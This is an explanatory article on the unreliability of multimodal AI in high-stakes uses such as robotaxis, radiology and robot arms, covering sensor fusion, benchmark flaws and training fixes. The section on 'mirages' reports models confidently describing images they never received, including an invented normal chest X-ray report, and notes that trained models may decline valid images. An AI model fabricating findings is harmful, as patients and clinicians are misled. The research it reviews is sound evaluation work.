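# The unreliability of multimodal AI in high-stakes decisions: causes, evidence and standards for deployment

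## What multimodal decision systems are and what reliability means

A multimodal system is an AI system whose output depends on two or more kinds of input, or modalities, such as images, text, sound, laser distance measurements or a patient's laboratory values. Such systems operate driverless taxis, draft reports on medical scans and steer robot arms. Their average scores are often high, but their failures are hard to predict. In *Shift Happens*, a session at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ni and Goyal describe models that score well on curated tests but often fail unpredictably in real use.

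### Three families

Fused-sensor systems combine measurements of one scene from different instruments. For example, the latest robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, carries 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Electrek. Lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions with laser beams. Cameras capture what lidar cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Waymo also uses microphones to locate sirens before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo, 2026).

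Inside the car, one neural network merges camera, lidar and radar data into a picture of the objects around it. A second network uses the camera images to interpret what the scene means. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the car should still turn round or take another route. Both networks feed a decoder that proposes paths, and a separate layer checks each one before the car follows it.

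A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A doctor might give one a chest X-ray with a short clinical note and ask for a report. Google built its open MedGemma models for this kind of work. General chatbots also accept medical images, but their makers set limits. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, states that its model Claude is not designed for complex diagnostic scans such as CT or MRI, and OpenAI's *Images and vision* rules out all specialised medical images.

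Vision-language-action models control robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes how developers make them by further training a vision-language model to output movements. To control a typical robot arm, the model receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the can on the tray" and readings of the arm's position. It returns a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, which the motors carry out without anyone reading it first.

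The families overlap. Waymo's car, for example, uses a vision-language model to deal with burning vehicles. Waymo judges such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone, so the car relies on its sensor-fusion network for quick reactions.

### One X-ray through the pipeline

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, a doctor types two lines of history, and the hospital's software sends both to a vision-language model.

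The software first resizes the image. MedGemma 1.5, according to Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), works on images of 896 by 896 pixels, with 256 levels of intensity in each colour channel. Any detail finer than that grid is lost before the model processes the image. The earlier *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) found that many medical image tasks worked reasonably well at half that width and height, but this is more reassuring for large findings, such as an enlarged heart, than for fine ones, such as a hairline fracture. CT scans lose more because MedGemma 1.5 accepts at most 85 slices per query. For a longer study, the software picks 85 at even spacing, so a small lesion can fall between two of them. General-purpose models have similar limits. On Anthropic's standard-resolution models, for example, an image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels shrinks to 1,269 by 952. Claude also receives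 no image metadata, so a date or left-right marker that exists only in the file header never reaches it.

The encoder, a neural network, then turns regions of the image into lists of numbers called visual tokens. MedGemma 1.5 converts 85 slices into 21,760 tokens, or 256 per image, so each token represents about 3,100 pixels. Some research designs are much coarser. The network in *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026) divides a chest X-ray into a seven-by-seven grid, which gives 49 tokens. Each token holds 768 numbers, so it contains far more information than a shade of grey, but training determines which information is kept, and a rare finding may be left out.

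In the standard design, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out plainly, a small network called a projector or connector then converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

answer = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

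Here x is the image, ψ is the encoder, CONN is the connector, σ is the text, and φ turns the text into tokens. FLAT joins the two sets of tokens end to end, and LM is the language model that generates the answer.

Li and colleagues measured the connector's effect in three small open models that are now old. Their first test identified each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar numerical representations, and checked how many were still neighbours after the connector. Roughly half were in two of the models. In the third, Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% changed, yet its ability to find pictures of the same bird species more than doubled. Changing which images are neighbours can evidently improve a representation, so this test alone does not prove that information was lost.

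Their other test is more convincing. They trained a network to rebuild the encoder's output from the connector's output and mapped the regions where it failed. Those regions predicted wrong answers. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, the model LLaVA wrongly answered "18", and the network could not rebuild several of the patches that held the answer. A team from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia has a similar complaint about encoders. It dropped the separate encoder from its robot model NEO-VLA because encoding discards the local geometry, edges and depth that a gripper needs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026).

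The image tokens are then combined with the text, and from this step on the system can invent information as well as lose it. The 49-token system above, for example, cuts every written report at 128 tokens, which can remove the conclusion because radiologists usually put it last. Invention is possible because a language model continues a sequence with probable words, and nothing in the formula requires a word about the lungs to come from the image rather than from the doctor's note or from what reports usually contain. More text creates more opportunities for this. One report-writing system, CXRMate-ED, puts triage data, medicines, the reason for the examination and the patient's history in a single prompt with the image tokens, and *ICGF-CXRMate* (2026) warns that this may bring in clinical information irrelevant to the image. Robots can make the opposite mistake and ignore the text. In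 their training data, a long run of images and movements shares one instruction, so a model can learn to act on the camera view alone, a shortcut that *APT* (2026) was designed to remove.

The last loss comes at the output. "No acute abnormality" reads the same whether the model gave that sentence a narrow lead over the alternatives or an overwhelming one. A doctor who sends the patient home on the strength of it acts on the sentence. (Whether a confidence score can restore what the sentence leaves out is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers.)

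### Reliability and average accuracy

The engineering definition of reliability predates AI but applies well to it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines an AI system as reliable if evidence shows that it does its job dependably for a set length of time under conditions specified in advance. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and results from tests that apply that definition under those conditions. A reliable system may still fail, but its failures are limited and foreseeable.

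Average accuracy leaves most of that out. A model's score can also change greatly with the definition of failure. MedGemma 1.5 scores 89.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, on a test set of chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection for which radiologists had settled the labels and the testers had excluded uncertain cases. It scores 41.5 on another test set from the same collection, in which every missing or uncertain label counted as "condition absent".

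An average also doesn't show which outputs are wrong. Google Research's *MedGemma* reports that a US board-certified radiologist judged 81% of the X-ray reports from an early MedGemma model accurate enough to lead to similar patient management. The study was unblinded, but even if the figure is accurate, a hospital can't tell from it which reports are in the other 19%.

Two imaginary systems make the difference clear. Each reads 1,000 chest X-rays a day with 90% accuracy. System A is right on every adult and wrong on every child, and children make up a tenth of the patients. System B is wrong on 100 X-rays a day, with no known pattern.

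A hospital can deploy System A immediately by using the date of birth on file to send every child's X-ray to a radiologist. The machine then reads the other 900 correctly. Finding System B's 100 errors means checking all 1,000 films, which removes most of the reason for having it. B cannot work alone, but it could still work as a second reader after a radiologist has reached a conclusion, in a task where errors do little harm, or behind an independent check like the one on Waymo's planned paths. A's advantage depends on someone having found the pattern through testing, and on the hospital being able to recognise the kind of case A gets wrong when it arrives. It also depends on the patients, because A's accuracy would be zero in a children's hospital.

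*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. It splits reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper also holds that a system with expected failures is preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably, which is too strong as a general rule. Aviation tolerates unforeseen failures by making them extremely rare, and the paper itself quotes the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. System B can't be defended on those grounds, because its error rate is one in ten.

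### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People call an AI system unpredictable for reasons that need different remedies.

A system is inconsistent if it sometimes gives different answers when run again on the same case. For System B, this affects whether repeated runs can reduce errors. If B's errors are independent from run to run, taking the majority answer of three runs cuts the error rate on a yes-or-no question from 10% to 2.8%. If B is wrong about the same 100 films every time, repeating the runs doesn't reduce the error rate.

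A change that should not matter sometimes flips a system's answer, which is a failure of robustness. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some robot models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. The MedGemma 1.5 team found in its own testing that rewording the prompt sometimes changed the score significantly.

A system can also be unreliable in the sense that nobody can say in advance which cases it will get wrong. This distinguishes System A from System B, and it can be true even of a perfectly consistent system. Google's testers ran MedGemma 1.5 once per case with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. At that setting, a model should give nearly the same answer every time, but it may still be wrong about a patient whose case no one would have flagged beforehand.

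### Fifty steps at 99%

A robot clearing a table or a car crossing a city makes many decisions in a row, and small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 50 steps all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, the robot could fail only about one step in 5,000, a success rate of about 99.98% per step.

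Independence between steps is an assumption, and real failures often share a cause. If every failure happens on the 1% of days when the camera lens is dirty, and every step fails on those days, then each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but so do 99% of tasks. At the opposite extreme, no task contains more than one failure, and half of all tasks fail. A 99% success rate per step is therefore consistent with a task success rate anywhere from 50% to 99%.

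When one component backs up another, assuming that their errors are independent makes the system look safer than it is. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 100 will both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but up to once in 100 if the same conditions cause both to fail. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components in multi-agent AI systems without evidence of independence, and the same warning applies to sensors.

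The steps may also differ in difficulty. A gripper can be two millimetres off without failing, but its next movement then starts from a position slightly less like those in its training data, and the movement after that starts from a position even less like them. Roboticists call this compounding error. Action chunks reduce it, which is one reason they are now standard for robot arms.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

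The same error rate can be trivial in one setting and intolerable in another, most obviously because errors differ in severity. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and they note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An average hides those few, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, safe behaviour 99% of the time would mask a disaster in the remaining 1%.

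Whether an error can be undone is a separate consideration. A hospital can correct a wrong line in a report if somebody notices it the same afternoon, but not once a surgeon has removed a kidney because of it. The time available for correction also matters, and it can be too short for any human reviewer to step in. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter".

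The last consideration is who bears the harm. A robotaxi passenger can weigh the risk against the benefit and decline the ride, but a cyclist in the next lane has no such choice. Nor does a patient whose hospital bought AI software, or a man whom police arrest because a program matched his face to a blurred photograph. Because these people cannot refuse the risk, whoever deploys the system must show that it is reliable enough.

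## Answers that do not depend on the image

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture without using the picture. It can often guess well from the wording of the question, and training rewards a correct guess as much as a correct answer based on the image. Researchers call an answer grounded when it depends on what the input contains. Ungrounded answers are hard to spot because many of them are correct.

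### Why training allows it

Even in early tests, models could answer some questions about images correctly without using the image. In VQA, a large set of questions about photographs released in 2015, "tennis" was the right answer to so many questions about sport that a model could do well on them by always giving that answer. Researchers called such regularities language priors. A revised version in 2017 paired most questions with a second, similar photograph that had a different answer, so a model that ignored the photographs could not get both right.

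In standard training, the model assigns a probability to the correct answer and pays a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculated how much extra a model pays for never using the image:

L(text only) − L(text and image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Each L is the lowest average loss such a model can reach. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains when the image V is also given. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information about the answer that the image adds to the question.

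Suppose many questions in a training set ask whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the answer is no 95% of the time. The uncertainty without the film is only 0.29 bits, so ignoring every film raises a model's average loss by at most 0.29 bits per question. If half of the films showed a collapsed lung, the increase could be as much as one bit. The rarer the finding, the less training penalises a model for ignoring the film, even though doctors take the X-ray to look for that finding.

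Ahmed and colleagues argue that training only weakly pushes a model to use the image, though even a small penalty for ignoring it should have an effect eventually. The language half of the model has already had long pretraining on text and predicts answers well from the start, which leaves little error for the visual half to learn from. Training data also pair every question with its own picture, so the loss never depends on how the model handles a blank or mismatched one. Given such a picture, the model may answer as if it had the one that usually accompanies that kind of question.

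In one experiment, researchers further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on questions paired with their correct images. Its accuracy on real images rose from 49% to 56%. But when shown blank or wrong images, it answered as if they were the correct ones 96% of the time, up from 45% before the extra training.

The mathematics compares the best possible models of each kind, though, so it doesn't prove that any actual model ignores its images. The benefit of having the image also varies by subject, with accuracy gains ranging from 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

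### Describing pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions that presuppose a picture and sent them to leading models with no picture attached. The set, named Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, ranging from brain scans to licence plates. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the non-existent picture without any sign of doubt. This differs from the usual hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a picture that does exist.

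Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages, or descriptions of images it had not been given, more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard format that described clear lungs and a heart of normal size and concluded "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected". If a breathless patient's X-ray failed to upload, a doctor could not tell that sentence from a real result. When asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, and each gave supporting microscopic detail.

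Common evaluation prompts made the problem worse. Testers often add an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data" because it improves scores when images are present. When Asadi and colleagues added that line, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate on blank and wrong images doubled to 90% when they told the model to answer directly.

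Consumer chat products acknowledged a missing image more often than the same companies' models did through the programming interface that hospital software would use. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed the difference. Hospital software that adds such a line automatically but fails to send the image would create the same conditions.

The 60% figure depends on an automated judge, GPT-5, which counted a response as a mirage if it found neither uncertainty nor a mention of the missing image. Ahmed and colleagues checked a judge of the same design, running on a smaller model, against human labels for 420 responses. It caught 96% of the mirages, but more than half of the responses it flagged were not mirages. Their test included wrong images, and a judge that reads only text will also count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. That error cannot occur when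 there is no image, so the Phantom-0 rates are probably more accurate.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a description and final diagnosis of scans that didn't exist, 200 times in each of five fields: chest X-rays, brain MRI, heart tracings, skin moles and pathology slides. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them, including heart attacks and melanomas, which need urgent treatment. This fits the idea that a model describes a typical scan from its training data, since scans that show an abnormality are more likely to be included there. The test covered only one model, and every prompt falsely stated that there was an attachment, so the results can't be used to estimate how often failed uploads would cause false alarms. GPT-5's invented report of a clear chest X-ray is an example of the opposite danger, because a false normal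 result could send a sick patient home.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading models the questions from six established benchmarks without the images. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. A model that gets 45% of questions right without images and 60% with them has a mirage score of 0.75. Across the benchmarks, the models' average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.80. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

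These figures overstate the problem because the score does not correct for guessing. On questions with four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so a model that is right 60% of the time with images would score 0.42 (25/60) if it only guessed without them. If the same model is right 45% of the time without images, subtracting chance from both accuracies gives (45 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 0.57, rather than 0.75. Guessing inflates the score more on yes-or-no questions, the only kind that Asadi and colleagues took from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that is right 75% of the time with images would have a mirage score of 0.67 if it guessed at random without them.

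Asadi and colleagues give full counts for three models on three of the benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). The last column of the table corrects for chance accuracy, which is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
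|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
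| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could get roughly half of their above-chance accuracy from text alone, while Gemini 3 Pro needed images for most of its above-chance accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's results also seem inconsistent with one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added for every model on every benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 points without images on MicroVQA, and images added 37. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38 without images, and images added 40. Separate test runs might explain the discrepancy.

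Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays showed, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

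This result seriously undermines the benchmark, because if the wording and answer options predict the answer this well, a high score on ReXVQA can't establish that a model reads X-rays. It is weak evidence about radiologists, whose skill is in reading films rather than knowing how one benchmark phrases its questions.

### Telling a model to guess, and cleaning the benchmarks

Benchmark designers have long tried to remove questions that models can answer without the image. A common method is to tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and drop the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses many such questions. On all three benchmarks in the table, GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it to guess than when they removed the image without telling it. MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet silent removal still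 gave the higher score in 23 of its 30 subjects, while telling the model to guess did so in five.

Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image exists, using patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess, though they acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. A more mundane explanation is that the instruction to guess makes the model more cautious or changes how it approaches the task. In a related test, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned patterns, or even actual questions, from public test sets.

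Their remedy, B-Clean, runs every candidate model without images, removes each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and compares the models on the rest. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each benchmark. Chance could account for much of that. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of questions with five options (1 − 0.8³) and 58% of questions with four.

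The scores on the remaining questions understate what a model can do with an image. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. B-Clean keeps only questions the model got wrong from the text alone, so any lingering influence of the text lowers the score. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. The ranking of those models changed little. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of them and ended one or two points apart.

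### Stress tests on journal cases

Medical journals publish teaching cases in which readers choose an answer from a patient's history and a picture. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 cases from JAMA, but from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Answering correctly without the picture is not in itself a fault, since a detailed history is sometimes enough for a doctor too. These cases also allow finer tests than removing the picture.

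A hand-picked subset of the New England Journal cases is more revealing, because the correct answer requires the picture. On this subset, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with pictures and 37.7% without, when chance was 20%. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without pictures because it often declined to answer. Declining was the right response, but the scoring ranks GPT-4o far below GPT-5 for it. Refusals also affect the mirage score, since a model that declines every question without an image scores zero, however much the text reveals about the answers.

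GPT-5's extra 18 points evidently came from clues in the original set of answer options, which a model might have memorised or learned to narrow down by elimination. Shuffling the options cut its text-only score to 32.0%. Replacing wrong options with other plausible ones lowered the score step by step, to exactly 20% when all four were replaced. With the images present, the same replacements raised accuracy to 90.9%. Replacing one wrong option with "unknown" raised the text-only score to 42.9%, so GPT-5 still picked diagnoses when it could have answered "unknown".

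Another test replaced the picture with one that supports a different option and left the text unchanged. A model that relies on the picture should switch to that option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. This is imperfect evidence that the models ignored the picture, because the patient's history may still fit the original diagnosis, and a careful doctor might also hesitate.

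The models' written reasoning was little help in catching these errors. Manual review found correct answers based on features that weren't in the image, and cases where the reasoning made an early misreading worse. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on both the New England Journal cases and VQA-RAD for every model except the smaller o4-mini. Asadi and colleagues also found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. A doctor who reads only the explanation can't catch an invented finding, because that requires checking the film.

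### Two possible mechanisms

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the cause in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image. The label was "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image. Rewording a question sometimes flipped the label, which gave them pairs of nearly identical questions that were about the same image but had opposite labels. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations.

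On VQA-RAD, linear probes on the model's main internal pathway were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance was 50%. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time, respectively. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the Qwen probes did little better than chance, at 57% to 58%. A probe that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 96% or more on VQA-RAD, but this is less impressive because the labels also come from comparing those two runs.

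Ben-Levi and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmarks to two failures. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model takes the answer from the wording and ignores the image. In the second, called a spurious image, the model forms internal visual content that the input doesn't support and answers from that. They expect spurious images to be the main failure on VQA-RAD because its short questions contain few clues to the answer. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of VQA-RAD's mirage-like examples as ones a person would need the image to answer, compared with only half of MedXpertQA's.

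They also measured what the wording is worth to the model itself, with a quantity they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

Here a* is the correct answer, Q is the question, and Q∅ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?". A positive value means the wording of the question makes the correct answer more probable. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD, the wording made the correct answer less probable on average, yet mirage-like responses were still common. A spurious image would explain this, but so would a tendency to give the usual answer to short radiology questions.

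Ben-Levi and colleagues call the split a hypothesis, and one of their checks counts against a simple version of it. When they trained separate probes on questions that people can and can't answer from text, accuracy stayed near 60% for both. If the split is real, removing textual clues from questions would reduce textual bias but not address spurious images.

The evidence suggests that the problem arises late in the pipeline, in the language model. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no detectable signal of mirages in the vision encoder or the connector. Ahmed and colleagues trained the connector of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to match questions with the right images, and the model's mirage rate rose from 45% to 73%, so better visual tokens apparently don't stop a language model from answering without them.

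### Training models to decline

Training on examples of bad input worked much better. After training the connector, Ahmed and colleagues showed the model each question four times: with its own image, with a black one, with a wrong image from the same domain and with a wrong image from another domain. The correct response to the last three was to decline. They did this with ten open models in 15 training runs. The models answered as if the image were valid on 45% to 88% of blank and wrong images before this training, and on 3% to 18% afterwards.

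The bad images were essential. When Ahmed and colleagues instead taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unanswerable questions about valid images, the rate was 77%. Training with blank images as the only bad input eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still accepted 92% of wrong images.

The full method works least well on wrong images from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray, where a hospital would least want errors. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate on these images fell only from 38% to 24%, while it fell from 74% to 0.4% on blank images and from 24% to 3.5% on images from another domain. Chest X-rays were among the hardest domains.

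The trained models also decline more valid images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average, and in one run of InternVL3-8B it reached 44%. Instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when in doubt, with no training, reduced mirages to 7%, but the model then rejected 38% of valid images.

### Faulty benchmarks and faulty models

When a model answers correctly without the image, the problem is mostly with the benchmark. It is sensible for a model to use the text, and a question that can be answered from the text alone can't test vision. But confidently describing an image that doesn't exist is a fault in the model, and a better benchmark won't fix it.

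The hardest failure to measure is when a model receives the right image but gives it too little weight. Removing the image can't show whether this happens, because a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it has it. Asadi and colleagues state that they are not claiming models never use images, and Gemini 3 Pro's gains of 36 to 40 points are good evidence that it uses them.

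Most of these models are at least a year old and their makers have since replaced them, so the results may not hold for current models. The trend among the models tested was mixed. On all three benchmarks in the table, Gemini 3 Pro got fewer questions right without images than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more with images. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 28% in the 72-billion-parameter model. On Phantom-0, however, some newer models produced mirages more often than their predecessors. If Ahmed and colleagues are right that the training objective causes the problem, increasing model size alone is unlikely to remove it.

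A hospital can test the model it plans to use. Asadi and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include runs with each input removed. For chest X-rays, the hospital could take a few hundred past cases and run each with its film, with no film and with another patient's film. The informative cases are those with a finding that the patient's history doesn't suggest. If the model reports the finding only when it has the right film, its report depends on the film. Unchanged reports on healthy patients would show little, because a clear chest is often the most likely report even without a film.

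Ordinary software can stop a missing or completely black image before it reaches the model. A sharp, valid X-ray of the wrong patient will pass that check, and models trained to decline unsuitable images also accept this kind most often.

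## When inputs disagree or one is missing

When hospital software attaches the wrong patient's X-ray, the image may contradict the doctor's note, and a careful reader could then catch the mistake. Whether a multimodal system catches it depends on how it combines its inputs and on what its training rewarded.

### Three ways to combine inputs

Fusion is the step where a system combines information from different modalities. In early fusion, one network receives all the inputs together, either raw or lightly processed. For example, a driving system might attach lidar distances to the pixels of a camera image. The network can then learn detailed relationships between the two, such as an edge in the image that coincides with a jump in distance. But it never produces separate camera and lidar answers that another component could compare, and a faulty reading can distort every later step.

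In late fusion, a different network makes a separate prediction from each modality, and a final rule combines the predictions. Disagreement is easy to detect because the predictions can be compared directly, but a rule that simply averages them hides it. Late fusion also loses detail. If the camera and the lidar each pick up a weak sign of a pedestrian, both networks may discard it before their predictions are combined.

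Most vision-language models combine images and text using attention. For each word of the answer, the network scores the image and text tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents. It recalculates the weights for every input, so it can rely more on text when an image is blurred. When the image and text conflict, attention still averages them, and giving more weight to one leaves less for the other. Later layers can detect the conflict, but only if using that information improved the network's results during training.

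### Weighting by precision

Statistics offers an ideal for combining measurements. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, with independent errors that average zero and have known variances. The most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight equal to its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

x̂ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If a camera puts an object at 30 m with a standard deviation of 4 m, and lidar puts it at 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, the weights are 1/16 and 1. The combined estimate is 20.6 m, with a standard deviation of 0.97 m, slightly smaller than lidar's alone.

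The standard deviation would still be 0.97 m if both sensors had reported 20 m, because the formula does not include the difference between the readings. This is correct for ordinary measurement errors but badly wrong if the lidar reading is a false return, such as an echo from road spray. If the object is really at 30 m, the estimate is off by 9.4 m, almost ten standard deviations, and the car may brake hard unnecessarily.

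The system should check whether the readings are compatible before averaging them. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √(4² + 1²), or 4.1 m, so a gap of 10 m is 2.4 standard deviations. Ordinary errors produce a gap that large about 1.5% of the time, which is suspicious but not conclusive for sensors that take many readings a second. The system should treat both distances as possible, allow for the nearer one, and check the radar and the next few scans. If the echo disappears, the system should use the camera's estimate of 30 m, with its standard deviation of 4 m. If the camera had reported 40 m, the gap would have been nearly five standard deviations, which ordinary errors produce about once in 800,000 readings.

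### Why trained systems depart from the ideal

A neural network learns from examples how much to rely on each input, and training tends to favour the modality it learns fastest. Once that modality predicts most answers well, the others have little error left to learn from, as happens to the visual half of a vision-language model. Researchers call this modality competition. *Modality Competition* (2022), the original theory, holds that a jointly trained network learns to use only some of its modalities, the ones that happen to correlate more with the random starting values of their encoders. A network can therefore neglect an input for reasons unrelated to how reliable that input will be in use.

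Ordinary training also does not reward a model for reporting a conflict. It would penalize a model for writing "the film and the note disagree" because the reference answer contains no such sentence.

A model may still contain the information needed to report a conflict between its inputs. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) tested four open models on pictures with false captions, such as a dog labelled "A photo of a cat", and asked them to report either the picture or the caption. Simple classifiers trained on activations from the models' final layers could tell matching pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly. Yet nearly every model became less accurate when the other input was misleading, and most wrong answers came from that input. In Qwen2.5-VL, amplifying one attention head that promotes whichever input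 the question asks about improved the model's answers on nearly every dataset.

Similar failures occur when a picture contradicts what a model has learned to expect. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten open models pictures such as a blue banana. The researchers could recover the colour shown from a model's early layers about equally well whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow". Larger models favoured the picture more often, with the rate rising from 75% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL to 96% in the 72-billion-parameter version. Both experiments used obvious conflicts, so they don't establish that a model also registers a subtle mismatch between two chest X-rays.

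### Text against image

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a false description that supported a wrong answer, and the prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. The table shows how often six of the models followed the false text rather than the image, counting only cases in which they followed one or the other.

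| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% |
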